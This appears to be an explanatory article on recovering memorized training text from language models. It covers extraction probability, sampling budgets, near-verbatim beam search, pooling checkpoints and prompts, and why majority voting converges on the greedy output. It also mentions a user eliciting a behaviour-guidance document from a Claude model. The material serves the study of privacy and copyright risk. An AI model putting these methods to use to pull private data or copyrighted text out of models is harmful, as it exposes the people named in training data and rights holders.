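# Recovering memorized training text by combining many outputs of a language model

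## What does it mean to recover memorized text from a language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and some of that writing can be recovered afterwards. Given the right opening words, the model outputs a passage from its training data word for word, or nearly so. Researchers call recovering text this way training-data extraction. They study it mostly because of privacy and copyright, since training data can contain phone numbers and whole novels, but developers also train models on documents that describe how the model should behave. In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to output such a document, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, confirmed that it was based on a real training document, according to Gizmodo's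 *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*.

A single output can be wrong, incomplete or invented. The obvious remedy is to run the model many times and combine the results. How the model generates text and what the person running it already knows determine whether this recovers more true text than one query does, and when anyone should trust the combination.

### How a model generates text

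Language models work with tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A separate procedure then picks one token and adds it to the text. The model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats until the output ends.

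Suppose the training data contains the invented sentence "The keeper lit the lamp at dusk", each word is one token, and the model is prompted with "The keeper lit the". The model assigns "fire" a probability of 0.45, "lamp" 0.40 and "stove" 0.15. After "lamp", most of the probability falls on one word at each step, with 0.90 for "at" and then 0.95 for "dusk". After "fire", the probability is spread over more words. The most likely is "and" at 0.30, and "slept" then has 0.40. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so "lamp at dusk" has 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.34, and "fire and slept" has about 0.05.

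Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so roughly one sample in three will read "lamp at dusk". Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step. Here it always yields "fire and slept", because "fire" is more likely than "lamp", even though the whole training sentence is about six times as likely as the whole sentence that greedy decoding produces.

Temperature is a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. In the example, a temperature of 2 brings the three candidates' probabilities closer together, to about 0.40, 0.37 and 0.23, while a temperature of 0.5 spreads them out to about 0.53, 0.42 and 0.06. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "fire" approaches one, so a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding.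 Many extraction experiments also use top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, commonly the top 40.

Greedy decoding should give the same output every time, but on real servers it often does not. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens before they began to differ. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. That order depends on how many requests a server is processing together, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Once the engineers removed that dependence, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Repeating a temperature-zero query on a commercial service may therefore produce some variation, but this is a poor substitute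 for deliberate sampling.

### Memorization and extraction

A good model gives high probability to plenty of text that was never in its training data. For example, it can correctly continue a count from 1 to 100 or finish a stock phrase. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a training text as memorized if the model gives it a higher probability than general predictability explains. To estimate how much predictability explains, researchers can measure the probability the model gives to matched controls, which are comparable texts known to be absent from the training data.

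Comparing results with text outside the training data matters most for short passages. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 controls from entries dated after the training cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10. It did so for 7.54% of the training passages. It also did so for 1.84% of the controls, a false-positive rate about a quarter as high, since the model could not have memorized them. Longer matches are rarer but far better evidence of memorization. When the researchers required the next 50 tokens, about 37 words, the rate fell to 0.74% for training passages and 0.04% for controls.

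Extraction is the narrower notion of getting a memorized text to appear in the output. Earlier definitions admitted trivial cases. In the first paper on extraction from language models, in 2021, Carlini and colleagues counted a string as extractable if some prompt made it the model's most likely continuation. They conceded in a footnote that a request to repeat a given sentence would satisfy this for any string. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues allowed any prompt that an adversary could write without access to the training data, which also allows such requests. Matched controls handle these cases without a special rule, because a model repeats control sentences as readily as training sentences, so the repetition is not evidence of memorization.

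A model can also memorize text that is impractical to recover. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B gave passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* higher probabilities than any they measured in a matched control, a later novel by the same author. Passages covering only 12.3% of the book were likely enough to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest can be detected from the model's probabilities but not by reading its outputs.

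### The prefix-suffix test

The standard test for extraction splits a known training text into a prefix and a suffix. The tester gives the model the prefix and checks whether the output matches the suffix. Usually both parts are 50 tokens long, the decoding is greedy, and the result is a yes or a no.

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how that version misses memorized text. In one example, the open model Pythia 12B matched the first 36 tokens of the suffix under greedy decoding. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. With the correct token in place, every later token of the true suffix would have ranked first. Top-k sampling reproduced the entire suffix with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six tries.

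Hayes and colleagues proposed replacing the yes-or-no result with the extraction probability, which is the chance that one sample from a given prefix reproduces the memorized suffix. A tester who has the original text and can read the model's probabilities can calculate this without sampling, by running the model once over the full text and multiplying the probabilities of each suffix token.

Exact matching counts an output as a failure even if only one comma differs. Near-verbatim matching allows a small, stated number of edits, each of which replaces, inserts or deletes one token. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this makes a large difference. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and the model Llama 1 13B, the exact suffix had a probability of 0.1431. Two close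 variants had probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671, so the chance of getting the passage in exact or nearly exact form was at least 0.3579. The true figure is hard to calculate because there are so many variants. For a 50-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, allowing just two replacements produces more than a trillion variants, nearly all with negligible probability.

However, an edit count doesn't measure how much each edit changes the meaning. Replacing "must" with "may" counts as one edit, and so does replacing a comma with a semicolon. This hardly matters for a novel, but it could matter a good deal for a document that sets rules, and a near-verbatim recovery of such a document doesn't show which words are wrong.

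### Many instances, one set of weights

An instance is one separate run of a model. A hundred chat sessions with the same model are a hundred instances, but they all use the same weights, the numbers fixed during training that determine every next-token distribution. With the same prompt and settings, the instances draw from the same distribution, and their samples differ by chance, like repeated rolls of one die.

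Samples from a language model can be statistically independent of one another and still not be independent evidence about the training data, because they all reflect the same model's errors. If the trained model favors "dawn" where the document has "dusk", most samples will have "dawn" there. Drawing more samples gives a more accurate estimate of the model's distribution but cannot show where that distribution differs from the document.

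Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much shared error limits the benefit of averaging answers, though on a task other than recovering memorized text. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers to the question share, and a leftover that varies from answer to answer. The leftovers were essentially uncorrelated, so the answers were independent apart from the shared error. But the shared part made up a median of 90.6% of the variance in error. By a standard formula from survey statistics, N answers with a shared fraction ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, or about 1.1 for 30 answers. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error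 of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had also been free of shared error on each question.

These were small models making guesses, and the figure of 1.1 does not apply to memorized text. A well-memorized passage may have almost no shared error, in which case a single sample is already right. But combining samples of memorized text still removes the error that varies between them and leaves the error they share.

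### Search, vote and score

People combine samples for different purposes, and results from one purpose often get quoted in support of another. Three uses need separate names.

Search needs only one output to match the true text, even if all the others are wrong. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent samples is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which approaches 1 as n grows for any p above zero. The difficulty is knowing which sample succeeded, which requires a verifier, an independent way to tell that an output is the true text. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with programming tasks, where a project's own test suite can check each attempt. On a set of real software issues, the share that one model solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

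Memorized text can sometimes be verified by outside means. Hayes and colleagues note that such means exist for checking whether a phone number or credit card number is real. Prose is harder to check and usually requires a second copy or a statement from someone who has the original, as when Askell confirmed the Claude document. With a verifier, search returns text that one can rely on. The prefix-suffix test assumes a perfect verifier, because the tester already has the suffix. Extraction rates from that test therefore measure how much memorized text is there to find. An outsider with the same samples but without the original has only unverified candidates.

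When no verifier exists, the remaining option is to vote among the outputs and keep the most common one. The template is self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced for reasoning problems. The method samples many worked solutions from one model and keeps the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. So voting can help even though the outputs all come from the same weights, when the right answer is the most common one and the wrong answers vary.

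Voting also has a limit. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that as samples accumulate, a vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often, right or wrong. They examined 256 samples from a small Llama model on each of 500 competition math problems. The most common answer was correct for only 45% of the problems, and the vote had largely stopped changing by about 64 samples. A correct answer appeared among the samples for 88% of the problems, so a verifier that could always recognize a correct answer would raise accuracy from 45% to 88%.

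Wang and colleagues designed their vote for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. A long document has no such set, and two samples of it may never match from start to finish. The vote therefore needs a unit, such as a token or a whole continuation, and the choice can change the winner. In the lamp example, a token-by-token vote begins with the word right after "The keeper lit the", where "fire" beats "lamp" by 45 to 40. A vote on whole continuations picks "lamp at dusk", because the outputs that begin with "fire" have many different endings. Either method returns the model's most common text but doesn't show that it is the true one.

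In scoring, by contrast, the person already has the document and wants to know whether the model trained on it, a task called membership inference. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung et al., 2025) describes a method that needs only the model's text outputs. The person gives the model the opening of the document, samples many continuations, measures how much of the real continuation each one reproduces in runs of consecutive tokens, and combines these measurements into a single score, for instance by taking the highest. If the score exceeds a threshold, they infer that the document was in the training data.

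Scoring can work even if no sample reproduces the whole passage, because partial overlap counts. Setting the threshold requires matched controls, since a high score means little until one knows how high comparable documents score when the model did not train on them. Scoring gives a judgment about the training data. It produces no text that the person did not already have, so a high success rate does not measure how much of an unseen document anyone could recover.

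## How much more text appears when the same prompt is run many times?

For a single memorized passage, the benefit of running a prompt many times depends only on the passage's extraction probability. Across a large set of passages, that probability ranges from nearly one to zero, so researchers have to measure the overall benefit. In experiments so far, taking many samples has recovered about 1.5 to 7 times as many passages as taking one greedy output. The multiple depends on the number of samples, how certain a match has to be, and whether small errors count. With only a few samples, sampling can recover fewer passages than the greedy output.

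### How many samples a match takes

Write p<sub>z</sub> for the extraction probability of a passage z. All n samples fail with probability (1 − p<sub>z</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, so the chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − p<sub>z</sub>)<sup>n</sup>, as in any search. For that to reach a required certainty p, the number of samples must satisfy

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p<sub>z</sub>)

Hayes and colleagues based a definition on this relation. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n samples from its prefix have a probability of at least p of containing the exact suffix. The tester chooses n and p, while p<sub>z</sub> depends on the passage, the model and the sampling settings.

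Greedy decoding fails to extract one passage from Pythia 12B, but each random sample has a 16.2% chance, or about one in six, of producing the passage's suffix. Six samples have only about a 65% chance of producing it at least once, and reaching a 95% chance takes 17 samples.

| Extraction probability | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
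| 0.162 | 4 | 17 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 528 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 5,296 |

For small probabilities, a 95% chance takes roughly 3/p<sub>z</sub> samples, so a passage that is ten times less likely needs ten times as many.

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 outputs from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with the calculated ones. They then mostly applied the formula to probabilities calculated in one pass over the original text, instead of sampling. The rates below for hundreds of thousands of samples were calculated this way.

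The same definition now covers diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that using more passes raises the chance of exact recovery. The order in which these models fill the blanks varies from run to run, so the tester can no longer get p<sub>z</sub> from one pass and has to average over several.

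### Ten thousand Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues ran their main experiment on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pythia models' public training data. They used the standard 50-token prefixes and suffixes, required an exact match, and sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at a temperature of 1. The Pythia models are small, date from 2023, and were not trained as chat assistants, so the percentages describe older models and not current products.

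Greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes with Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia 12B. With unlimited samples, the rates would reach at most 9.04% and 16.07%, about seven and five times the greedy rates.

Those maxima exist because top-k sampling can never produce a suffix that contains a token outside the 40 most likely. With Pythia 2.8B, this ruled out roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes. The maximum counts all the remaining suffixes, however improbable, and no realistic number of samples would reach it. At 500,000 samples per email, only 4.4% of the suffixes had a 90% chance of appearing. That is still more than three times the greedy rate, but taking that many samples for the whole set would require five billion outputs.

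Most of the practical gain comes from the early samples, because the extraction rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. Going from 10 samples to 100 added about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. In a separate run without the top-40 limit, about 250 of the suffixes were almost certain to appear within 100 samples, nearly twice as many as the roughly 130 that greedy decoding reproduced.

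With enough attempts, a model might also produce a suffix by luck, without having memorized it. To test for this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same calculation on 10,000 emails from a 2007 spam-filtering dataset that was not in the training data. At 500,000 samples and 90% certainty, the rate was 0.3%, compared with 4.4% for the Enron emails. When they required only a 10% chance of a match, the rate for the unseen emails stayed effectively zero until about 50,000 samples and remained below 1% even at very large budgets, compared with more than 5% for Enron. Luck therefore explains little of the result, but the comparison is loose because the two sets of emails come from different sources and may differ in how predictable they are. Matched controls would give a firmer estimate of the share due to luck.

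The best sampling settings depend on the number of samples. When a single sample had to have at least a 10% chance of reproducing the text, sampling from only the two most likely tokens gave an extraction rate of about 1.5%, higher than either greedy decoding or top-40 sampling. As the number of samples grew, top-40 sampling overtook it. Sampling from more tokens makes more suffixes possible, but more samples fail because they stray from the text the model rates most likely.

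### When one greedy output does better

Greedy decoding recovers more text than sampling does when few samples are drawn and the required certainty is high. Hayes and colleagues found that sampling from Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 attempts per email to approach the greedy rate when a suffix counted only if it had at least a 50% chance of appearing. When the threshold was a 99.9% chance, sampling needed more than 169 attempts. With fewer than 10 samples, the rate at high certainty was close to zero.

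A single sample can miss a memorized suffix because it can diverge from the true text at any of the 50 tokens. Suppose every token of a suffix has a probability of 0.95. Greedy decoding then reproduces the suffix every time, but a single sample reproduces it with a probability of 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. It takes 38 samples to have a 95% chance of reproducing it at least once. Running the greedy query once and then sampling recovers more text than either method alone, since each finds passages that the other misses.

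Larger models need fewer samples to exceed their greedy rate. At 90% certainty, Pythia 1B needed 150 samples and Pythia 12B needed 40. The gap between the greedy rate and the maximum was also wider for larger models and for phone numbers that appeared more often in the training data.

Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, independently found similar figures for Meta's Llama and OPT models. Random sampling overtook greedy decoding after 3 to 81 samples, and within about 20 in all but one comparison. At 30 samples, an attacker could extract up to 2.14 times as much as the single-query rate indicated. They used a fairly lenient standard, counting a passage as leaked after n samples if its probability of extraction in each sample exceeded 1/n, which gives at least about a 63% chance that it has appeared. Under a stricter standard, random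 sampling would need more samples to overtake greedy decoding, as happened with the Enron emails.

A greedy test can make the leakier of two models look safer, which could mislead a developer deciding which one to release. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate on the Enron emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size with the same training data. But under repeated sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of samples.

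### Counting near matches

All of these rates require the suffix to match exactly. To include near-verbatim matches, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used the total probability of all suffixes within five token edits of a 50-token original, and counted a passage as extractable if that total was at least 0.001.

The obvious way to estimate such a total is to draw many samples and count those within five edits of the passage. For a passage right at the threshold, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of at least one match. A reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples, which yield around 100 matches. Repeating that for thousands of passages takes too much computation.

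Their alternative adapts beam search, an old method that extends several partial texts side by side instead of only one. In the lamp example, greedy decoding commits to "fire" and never returns. A search that keeps two partial texts holds on to both "fire" and "lamp". One word later "lamp at" has a probability of 0.36 and "fire and" only 0.135, and the search ends with the training sentence in first place. The constrained version works as follows:

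1. Run the model on the prefix, take the 40 likeliest next tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, exactly as top-k sampling would.
2. Keep the 20 likeliest as partial continuations, each with its probability.
3. Extend each of the 20 with its own 40 likeliest next tokens. This gives 800 longer candidates, whose probabilities are the products of their tokens' probabilities.
4. Keep the 20 most probable candidates, discard the others and repeat step 3 until the last token.
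5. At the last token, keep all 800. Compare each with the true suffix, drop those more than five edits away and add up the probabilities of the rest.

The sum can be too low, because the search may have discarded a good candidate, but it cannot be too high. The search is deterministic, so one run is enough, and it takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

A search this narrow works because memorized text stays close to the model's first choices. For a 50-token suffix to have a probability of 0.001, its tokens must average about 0.87 each. A token that is not the model's first choice has a probability of at most one half, so the suffix can include at most nine such tokens. For the *Great Gatsby* passage whose exact suffix has a probability of 0.1431, the search found near-verbatim variants that raised the total to at least 0.716. On another passage from the novel, with Llama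 2 7B, the search found matches whose total probability was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 random samples, while a set of 20 random samples contained no match.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues then applied the method to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B.

| Method | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy output | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Constrained beam search, total probability at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

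On 5,000 Wikipedia passages written after the training cutoff, the rates stayed near zero. The main comparison is 2.57% against 1.42%, but the table also shows the separate effects of looking beyond the greedy output and accepting near matches. Looking beyond the greedy output multiplied the number of passages by 2.3 for exact matches and by 1.6 for near matches. Accepting five edits in the greedy output alone multiplied the number by 2.7, so for this model and this text, accepting near matches added slightly more than looking beyond the greedy output did.

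With Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 passages reached the threshold only when near matches counted, and for 1,289 of them the exact text had a probability of zero. The differences were typically trivial, such as a space next to a dash, but some small edits change a fact. In one Wikipedia passage that Hayes and colleagues print, the greedy output places a Polish village south-west of a neighboring one instead of east of it. The output still counts as a success under a rule that allows five edits, because it differs from the original by two of 50 tokens.

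Tiwari and Suh found that for 85% to 95% of names four tokens long, allowing wrong tokens did not make extraction easier. This does not contradict the finding that near matches add a great deal, because the measurements differ. Tiwari and Suh compared the chance of getting every token right with the chance of getting exactly one or exactly two wrong. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues add the near matches to the exact ones, so their total can only go up. Length also matters. An early mistake in a short name usually makes the later tokens wrong too, because the model predicts them from the mistaken one. When near matches to names did occur, the error was mostly at the end, as when a model wrote "Gimpo International" for "Gimpo Airport".

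Constrained beam search requires more access to the model than sampling does. The person running it must see the probabilities of the 40 most likely tokens at every step and be able to continue any partial text. A service that returns only finished answers allows neither. The last step also requires the original suffix, and a faster variant uses the suffix throughout to drop any partial text that can no longer end within five edits of it.

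Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues calculated that an outsider limited to ordinary sampling could recover 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* from Llama 3.1 70B within 100,000 attempts per passage, or 18.7% if near matches count. Both figures are far below the share of the book that the model has memorized.

### What other prompts and other models add

Resampling one model draws every output from the same distribution. If a passage has an extraction probability of 0.001 in one model and 0.3 in another, 20 samples from the first have a 2% chance of including it, while ten samples from each have a 97% chance. How much pooling models helps depends on how common such differences are.

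Earlier work had established that larger models and longer prefixes yield more memorized text on average, but Tiwari and Suh found that many individual passages don't follow this trend. They tested passages on five sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Between 27% and 40% of the passages, depending on the type of text, were easiest to extract at an intermediate model size. Between 33% and 41% were easiest to extract with a prefix of intermediate length. The smallest model was the best of the five at completing the name of a German foreign minister, with a probability of 0.46.

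In *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024), More, Ganesh and Farnadi measured what an attacker gains by exploiting this. They counted a passage as extracted if any combination of model and prompt in a given set produced it. Their main test used 100,000 passages from Pythia's training data, and their standard setup was Pythia 6.9B with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. They varied the prompt, the model size and the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training).

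Small changes to the prompt yielded over 20% more text. Some of these changes only shortened the prefix, which requires no new information. Prefixes of several lengths together extracted more than the longest one alone, even though it had 500 tokens. Adding random characters before the prefix also extracted a few new passages. Masking or deleting tokens inside the prefix sharply reduced extraction and added very little to the combined results. Combining outputs from several checkpoints had the largest effect of any single change, raising the extraction rate to about 1.5 times that of the best checkpoint. Combining two kinds of variation gave two to three times the rate of the standard setup, and adding a third brought a smaller further gain.

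Part of that two- to threefold gain comes from including better models and longer prefixes than the standard setup used. A test on personal information avoids this problem by comparing each pool with the best single setup. In this test, More and colleagues took 2,000 pieces of personal information from the Pile, gave the models the text leading up to each, and looked for the correct item in the next 100 tokens. The best single setup found 22.16% of the items, compared with 30.97% when pooling model sizes and 33.07% when pooling checkpoints.

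Removing duplicates from the training data, a common defense, lowered all the extraction rates, but pooling still helped. The pooled attack extracted as much from models trained without duplicates as the best single setup did from the ordinary models.

These results probably overstate how much pooling adds to repeated sampling. More and colleagues counted one output for each combination of model and prompt, so the pool also had more attempts than the single setup they compared it with. Sampling the best model as many times might have produced some of the extra passages. The probabilities that Tiwari and Suh calculated suggest that pooling would still have a real advantage, because many passages are most likely to come from a model other than the largest. Neither study compares the two approaches at an equal number of samples.

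Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a lucky match, particularly for a short item that may appear anywhere in 100 tokens. More and colleagues address this by citing other work in which even optimized prompts failed to extract text that a model had not learned. Running the pooled attack on matched controls would show how much of their gain is luck.

Few attackers will have the access these experiments assume. The Pythia project published 154 checkpoints of each model, all trained on the same data in the same order. Companies release models in several sizes and update them often, which is the situation More and colleagues have in mind, but an outsider usually can't tell whether two versions were trained on the same document.

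### Finding a match without the original

All of the gains in these experiments come from search, and the researchers can recognize a match because they have the original text.

Hayes and colleagues print another Wikipedia passage, about a Japanese handball player. Pythia 12B's greedy output gives 1984 as the year he competed at the Summer Olympics, while the article gives 1988. The true suffix has an extraction probability of 9.09%, so 32 samples have a 95% chance of including it. It would appear alongside fluent versions with the wrong year, and nothing in the outputs would show someone without the article which version is correct.

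Extra samples must also be checked. More and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker, unlike them, would have to pay to verify the additional outputs as well as to generate them. At an extraction probability of 0.001, an attacker who wants a 95% chance of getting at least one correct output has to check about 3,000, of which three on average are correct.

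## Can voting among outputs reconstruct a text nobody has seen?

Someone who has neither the original text nor a way to check candidates can still count the outputs and keep the most common one. This recovers a memorized passage if the model produces the true wording more often than any other. If the true wording makes up more than half of the outputs, a single greedy output also contains it, so voting on whole passages can beat greedy decoding only when the true wording is the most common output but makes up no more than half of the total. No published experiment seems to measure how often this happens with memorized text, so the case for or against voting rests on probability theory and results from other tasks.

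### What self-consistency votes on

In self-consistency, the method of Wang and colleagues, the vote covers only the final answer, which a program picks out after a phrase such as "The answer is". The reasoning before it can take any form. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find how far he rode between the stops. PaLM-540B's greedy output subtracts 20 from 60 and answers 40. Two sampled solutions reach the correct answer of 25. One subtracts both distances from 60, and the other first works out that the second stop was at mile 45. Both count as votes for 25 despite their different wording.

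Wang and colleagues suggest that correct solutions agree on their final answers more than incorrect ones do. Voting adds up the probabilities of many texts that end in the same answer, so the right answer can win even if no single text that contains it is especially likely. Their other results fit this explanation. With ordinary written reasoning, voting among 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's LaMDA-137B on grade-school math from 17.1% to 27.7%. When the model wrote only equations, which are shorter and can vary less, accuracy rose only from 5.0% to 6.5%. In a test with GPT-3, keeping the most probable sampled solution helped much less than voting.

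Only one sequence of tokens is correct when the goal is to recover verbatim text, so two outputs count as agreeing only where their wording matches. Some methods that recite text avoid this problem by voting on something else. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) describes a model that recites up to 20 passages from memory before it answers a trivia question. The vote is on the answers, so the passages can all differ. *VAA-CSEC* (2026) applies a vote to complete strings, which are 4 to 32 corrected versions of a faulty Chinese sentence, but the faulty sentence already supplies most of the wording. Someone trying to recover an unseen document has only the prefix to keep the outputs similar.

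### When the most common answer is right

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the jury theorem. Suppose that each member of a jury chooses between two verdicts, independently of the others, and is right with probability p. For an odd number of jurors n, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>, summed over all k greater than n/2,

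where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of n. As the jury grows, the share of correct votes settles at p. If p is above one half, P approaches 1. If p is below one half, P approaches 0, and a larger jury is more certain to be wrong.

In voting among a language model's outputs, each sample counts as one vote for the next token. If the true token has a probability of 0.9, it appears in 18 of 20 samples on average, and the chance that it fails to win a majority is about 7 in a million. But if the true token has a probability of 0.45, a rival has 0.50, and other tokens share the remaining 0.05, the chance that the true token gets more votes than any other tends to fall as the number of samples grows.

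| Samples | True token at 0.90 | True token at 0.45, rival at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% |
| 20 | over 99.999% | 36% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 29% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 5% |

The threshold of one half applies only to a choice between two options. With more options, the true token can win with far less than half of the votes, as long as it gets more than any other token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a correct answer that appears only 30% of the time and still wins because the wrong answers vary. If ten wrong tokens share the other 70% equally, a vote of 100 samples picks the true one more than 99% of the time.

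How many samples a vote needs depends on the lead. Let the two strongest candidates have probabilities t and r. The expected gap in votes grows in proportion to n, while its random variation grows only with the square root of n. For a small lead, the likelier candidate is therefore ahead with about 95% certainty after roughly

n ≈ 2.7 (t + r) / (t − r)²

samples. Halving the lead roughly quadruples the number. For 0.50 against 0.45, the formula gives about 1,000.

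Cases that fit the unfavorable half of the theorem are easy to find in practice. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a lot. For Qwen, the largest gain was 66 percentage points and the largest loss was 47. Voting could likewise improve a reconstructed document on average while making some passages worse, and nobody could tell which passages without the original.

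Voting corrects fewer errors when the model is stronger. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 scored 97.4% on an official 77-question law school admission test, whether graded on its first answer to each question or on the majority of five answers. When a leading model missed a question, it usually gave the same wrong answer all five times.

### Why a token vote leads to the greedy output

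The most direct way to vote on an unseen text is one token at a time. Someone gives the model the prefix, samples the next token many times, adds the most common result to the prefix and repeats. In each round all the samples come from the same distribution, so with enough of them the most common token is also the most probable one, which is the token greedy decoding chooses. The vote therefore reconstructs the greedy output, including its errors. Where temperature zero is available, one query gives the same text without the risk of picking the wrong token from too few samples.

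Changing the temperature changes how many samples the vote needs, but not which token wins in the long run, because raising every probability to the same power leaves their order unchanged. In the lamp example, "fire" leads "lamp" by 0.45 to 0.40 at a temperature of 1, and establishing that lead with 95% certainty takes about 900 samples. At a temperature of 2 it takes about 4,000, and at 0.5 about 200. If a service fixes the temperature above zero, a token vote can approximate the greedy output that the service doesn't offer. This requires the service to let the person continue from any partial text, since each round starts from a longer prefix.

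Collecting complete outputs once and then voting on the first word, the second word and so on takes less computation. But this can combine words from texts that don't belong together. In the lamp example, "fire" wins the first position. "At" wins the second because it appears after "lamp" in 36% of all outputs, while "and" appears after "fire" in only 13.5%. "Dusk" likewise wins the third. The result is "The keeper lit the fire at dusk", which is neither the training sentence nor the greedy output. It reads well, and possibly none of the outputs contains it.

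The person can prevent this by discarding, after each position, every output that differs from the winning text so far. That restores the greedy output, but the number of outputs left to count shrinks quickly. If each winning token has a probability of 0.9, only about 12 of 100 outputs remain after 20 tokens.

These methods would all give the same result if each token's probability were independent of the tokens before it, because the most probable passage would consist of the most probable token at each position. A vote on longer units can improve on greedy decoding only because an early token affects how predictable the rest of the text is.

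### Voting on whole passages

A vote on whole passages converges on the most probable complete text, which is sometimes better than the greedy output. Condorcet's theorem guarantees that the vote succeeds if the true passage has a probability above one half, but greedy decoding also succeeds in that case. The probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it cannot exceed the smallest of them. Every token in the true passage must then have a probability above one half, and greedy decoding picks them all.

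When the extraction probability is below one half, either method can succeed where the other fails. For the Pythia 12B passage with an extraction probability of 16.2%, Hayes and colleagues found that the true suffix as a whole is more likely than the greedy one. About 16 of 100 samples would be exact copies. With enough samples, a vote on whole passages returns the training text unless some other continuation is even more likely, while a token vote returns the incorrect greedy suffix.

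Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 1 13B on a passage from *The Great Gatsby* where the greedy continuation is wrong but slightly more probable than the true one (0.1477 versus 0.1431). In a vote among 100 samples, the greedy continuation would finish ahead about 50% of the time and the true one about 43%, with ties making up the rest. With about 37,000 samples, the vote would pick the wrong text 95% of the time. Search does far better on this passage, because 20 samples have a 95% chance of including the true text, and a verifier would pick it out.

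The wrong version in this example is within five token edits of the original, so a vote can recover the substance of a passage but miss its exact wording. This may be common, because a model often assigns probability to close variants of a memorized passage as well as to the passage itself. Cooper and colleagues measured the exact text's share of the total probability of near-verbatim outputs. For Llama 2 7B and *The Great Gatsby*, the median share was 27.5%. For passages that became extractable only in the 70-billion-parameter model, it was 12.9%. The researchers suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel or learned how spelling and punctuation normally vary.

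For half of the Wikipedia passages extractable from OLMo 2 7B, the exact text accounted for less than 0.03% of the probability of generating a near-verbatim copy, so it would appear in fewer than 3 of 10,000 outputs. A vote on whole passages would almost never choose the exact text, although it might well choose something close.

### Voting on chunks

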